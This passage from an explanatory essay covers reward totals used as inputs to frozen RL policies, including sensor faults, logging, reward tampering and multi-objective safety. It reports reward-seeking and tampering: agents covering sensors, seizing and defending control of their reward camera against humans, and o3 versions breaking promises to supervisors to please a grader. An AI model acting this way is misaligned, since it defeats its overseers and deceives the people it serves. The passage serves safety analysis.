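Counting lost readings as zero is cautious only if the failed sensor measures safety as a reward to accumulate. If the crate counter fails instead, the robot never clears a walkway. Counting lost readings as zero is also dangerous when the total measures harm. A drone that has spent 8 of its permitted 10 minutes above houses, but has a recorded total of 0, will take the 4-minute shortcut and exceed the limit.

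The double-counting fault is harder to notice because the recorded utility is 6, which is more than the robot could achieve with accurate counting. A dashboard that uses the same readings would show an improvement while the walkways filled up.

In the last row, the robot starts the shift with a false lead of four obstacles and moves crates until that lead is gone. Leftover totals of (5, 5) would not have affected this policy, because it depends only on the difference. With a safety budget, a leftover total matters even if it was accurate for the last trip. A drone that carried over 7 minutes would be too cautious, and one whose total reset to zero in mid-flight would have a whole new budget to use.

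Designers can reduce these risks by flagging missing readings and including that flag in the policy's inputs during training. They can also have the robot stop, or switch to a policy that doesn't use the totals.

Some experiments have tested frozen models on unreliable reward information. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, for example, lost messages removed both rewards and observations. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a related problem in language models. One model writes an answer, a second model scores it, and the first tries again with the feedback in its input. The survey reports that over repeated rounds the score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. The first model's parameters never change, so the change in its answers comes entirely from its input.

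### Testing and logging

If a tester puts the robot in front of an obstacle and the robot clears it, the tester has learned what the robot does at one pair of reward totals. At another pair, it may drive past the same obstacle. There are 55 possible pairs before the last slot, so testing 100 scenes at every pair would take 5,500 tests.

Ordinary trial runs can cover only 10 of the 55 pairs of totals, because with working sensors this robot's crate total always equals its obstacle total or exceeds it by one. The pair (1, 7) might never come up in testing, yet a faulty sensor could produce it on the first day of use. Testers therefore have to enter unusual totals by hand or disconnect a sensor during a run.

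They can also keep the scene fixed and vary only one total to find where the action switches. For this utility, raising the recorded number of cleared obstacles should never make the robot more likely to clear another. A network that breaks this rule has learned something wrong, even if its average score is good.

The totals matter after an accident too. A video might show the robot driving past an obstacle, but not whether its recorded total was 3 or 7. A useful log would contain:

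- the totals that the policy received before each action;
- the individual readings behind them, and whether each was a measurement, a prediction or a default value;
- the time of every reset.

An investigator could then rerun the frozen policy on the logged inputs with the total corrected and see whether the action changes. If it does, the false total explains the mistake; otherwise the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the policy itself. A sensor that was wrong all along won't show up in the log, so someone also needs to walk the aisles occasionally and count.

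The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a longer-term record called a Reward Report, in which designers set out a system's goals, its effects on different groups, its implementation and evaluation, and plans for maintenance. They update it as their choices and assumptions change. The rule for resetting the totals would belong in this report, because changing that rule can change the robot's behaviour without changing its parameters.

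### Services that never stop

Water networks and power grids run continuously, without the obvious end that a warehouse shift has. The ESR criterion applies to each episode separately, so the designers of these systems have to decide what counts as an episode.

The simplest choice is to total releases over a fixed period. If a plant may release 10 units of a pollutant per day and the total resets at midnight, it can release 10 units at 11 p.m. and another 10 at 1 a.m. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the software would have to store each hour's reading to drop it a day later. A fading total needs less memory. Before adding each new reading, the software multiplies the old total by, say, 0.9, so old releases gradually count for less. These rules define safety differently, and the policy has to train with the one it will use.

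Treating the whole service as one endless episode causes a stranger problem. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.99 and each objective can earn at most 1 per step. After 500 steps, all future rewards together can add no more than

$$\frac{0.99^{500}}{1-0.99}\approx0.66$$

to either total. If one objective is ahead by 1 at that point, the other can never catch up. With the smaller-of-two utility, the best policy would then serve the lagging objective for ever and ignore the other. Without discounting, the totals would keep growing until they were far outside the range that the policy met in training.

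### Does training make agents pursue reward?

The faults discussed so far are accidental. An agent might also pursue high reward readings instead of the task, or interfere with the sensors that produce them.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In the essay's main example, a person presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the agent to put the trash away. The agent may later work out what the button does and still have no motive to seize it, since pressing the button doesn't put away any trash.

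One objection is that training selects agents for getting high rewards. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects, so we can't tell from selection alone whether the agent will pursue reward, the goal or red objects.

The essay limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. These include Roijers and colleagues' EUPG but not multi-objective Q-learning or RAVI, because those two choose whichever action has the highest predicted utility. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern objects more broadly that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

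Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more worrying conclusion about highly capable agents. They argue that an agent can never tell from its observations whether its goal is the good state of the world that a reward represents or the reward signal itself.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. From past data, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by holding paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent concludes that it should control what the camera sees and protect that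 control from anyone who might interfere.

The argument assumes that the agent forms good hypotheses about where its reward comes from, plans rationally under uncertainty, finds both hypotheses plausible, can test them without giving up much, and can overcome human opposition. Cohen doesn't expect the argument to apply to a chess program, for which "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth.

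He replies to Turner by describing an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To succeed, the agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. He adds that agents without access to rewards after deployment will be of limited use in some contexts. If he is right, developers will have reasons beyond non-linear utilities to keep rewards available to deployed agents.

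### Evidence from language models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far models adjust their behaviour to what they think earns reward. They studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that an automatic grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

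| Version of the model | Broke the promise if the grader favoured finishing the task | Broke the promise if the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the earlier version, both figures were well below the rate before the researchers added the documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment, the team compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the cheating version by 86.

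These results don't contradict Turner's strict definition, since a model that broke its promise was still completing the task. But they weaken his essay's reassurance about language models. These models are pretrained on text about graders and rewards, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner says in the essay that he hasn't analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model.

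The experiment also shows that models can seek reward without receiving it as an input. The researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader through training documents, without giving them a running total of their rewards.

### When would an agent tamper with its totals?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent could corrupt its reward. The agent could change the rule that calculates the reward, or feed false information into that rule. In the paper's example of the second kind, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can get more reward by attaching small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

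They analyse such cases by drawing a diagram of what affects what. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of effects leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. They also show that if an observation, such as a running total, can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative.

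Their model covers agents that learn while deployed. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to agents that learn and act in separate phases, but leave the details to later work. Neither they nor Cohen and Turner discuss a frozen policy that takes an accumulated reward as its input, so the conclusions in the rest of this subsection are inferences from their arguments.

How the developers score the agent in training matters more than whether it sees its totals. Suppose the warehouse robot can also cover its obstacle sensor, which makes the software record four cleared obstacles per slot. If the training procedure calculates utility from the recorded totals, the best plan is to move eight crates and cover the sensor twice, which gives recorded totals of (8, 8) and a utility of 8, although the true totals are (8, 0). If the developers instead score each shift with an independent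 count, covering the sensor adds nothing to the utility and deprives the robot of information it needs. The best utility is 5, and the robot has a reason to keep its sensor clean.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that relies on the same camera as its reward rule. Covering the lens would deprive the agent of useful information, so it has less motive to tamper than if it and the rule used separate sensors. By this reasoning, a policy that needs accurate reward totals may have less reason to corrupt them than a conventional agent, which can do its task without seeing its rewards. But a motive to gain information can also cause trouble. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Similarly, a controller seeking precise totals might keep sending staff out to read meters.

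Freezing the policy removes one way an agent could learn to tamper. The essay *Two notions of a goal* points out that after a training cut-off, an agent only acts and no longer learns its goals from feedback. If the robot covers its sensor by accident after deployment, the false reading may change its next action, but it can't strengthen a habit of covering sensors. But freezing doesn't remove a habit the robot has already learned.

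Cohen's argument applies more directly to an agent that learns what to do from past rewards, like Gwern's agent with two arms, than to the warehouse robot, whose goal is fixed. It applies most of all if such an agent can form and test hypotheses within its memory.

A running score could also signal to a language model that a grader is present and what that grader values, while a missing score might suggest that nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues argue that without a grader, a reward-seeking model loses what kept its behaviour in line with its developers' intentions. Developers who put scores into a model's input would therefore have good reason to compare its behaviour with and without them.

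Among other precautions, Cohen suggests making an agent optimize only for rewards in the near future. Frequent resets of the totals could help, but only if the agent can't interfere with the resets. He warns that designers should compare the agent's planning horizon with the time it would need to break the clock that ends the episode, not with the much longer time it would need to take over the world.

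### The safety case for several objectives

Despite these risks, some researchers argue that agents with explicit objectives are easier to make safe. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) summarises two papers by Vamplew and colleagues. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018) proposed treating alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as a task with several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) argued that a separate reward for each aspect of alignment may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single number. Hayes and colleagues agree, and say these agents could handle ethical and legal restrictions as objectives.

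No weighted sum could select the robot taxi's balanced route, and the same can happen with a safety limit. Suppose a factory can choose among three plans, and its owner wants the most output with no more than 2 units of harm:

| Plan | Output | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 1,000 | 5 |

The owner wants plan B. If the designers subtract a fixed penalty *w* for each unit of harm, B scores higher than A only when *w* is below 40, and higher than C only when *w* is above 237.5. No value of *w* satisfies both conditions. A non-linear utility that equals the output when harm is at most 2, and zero otherwise, gives B the highest score.

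Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a non-linear utility to stop an agent from doing too much of a good thing. An agent that gathers as many resources as possible may leave too little for others. They suggest

$$u=-\left|\omega-\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right|$$

where ω is the amount that is enough. Utility rises until the return reaches ω and then falls. They acknowledge that such utilities may require an augmented state, which means that the safeguard depends on the running total. Suppose that ω is 10, there is no discounting, and the total sticks at 6. The agent keeps gathering because its recorded total is still too low. If it ends with 30, its utility is −20, and the feature that should have restrained it has driven it on.

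*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues against training language models on a single reward that adds safety and helpfulness together, because when the two conflict, raising the safety score can make a model less helpful or worse at reasoning. But developers can train a model on several scores for each complete answer without showing it any scores after deployment, so a model can have the advantages of multiple objectives without needing rewards in use.

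Other researchers expect a single reward to be enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising different reward signals in different environments could produce abilities as varied as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. This is a claim about where intelligence comes from, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that designers can write a single reward that is safe to maximise. Sutton's hypothesis is that one reward can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

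In the factory example, the designers could express the limit with a single reward at the end, equal to the non-linear utility: 10 for plan A, 50 for B and 0 for C. The claim that a scalar can't express the limit is therefore too strong, unless it refers to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. But if harm builds up unpredictably during the work, the agent still needs a running total, as the drone does with its safety budget.

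Designers could avoid the running total by using a weighted sum or a separate limit at each step, but, as with the toxic substances, that would change which behaviour counts as best. A limit that fails when a sensor fails is usually better than no limit, provided someone notices the failure. For the most serious harms, a separate device such as an automatic shut-off valve could enforce the limit even if the policy's totals were wrong. The device would need its own sensor, since the failure of a shared one could disable both protections at once.

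Explicit objectives also protect only what the designers have listed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) argues that people care about too many features of the world to describe them all to a machine. If the designers of the warehouse robot forgot about noise, the robot could balance crates and obstacles perfectly and still make the building too loud to work in.
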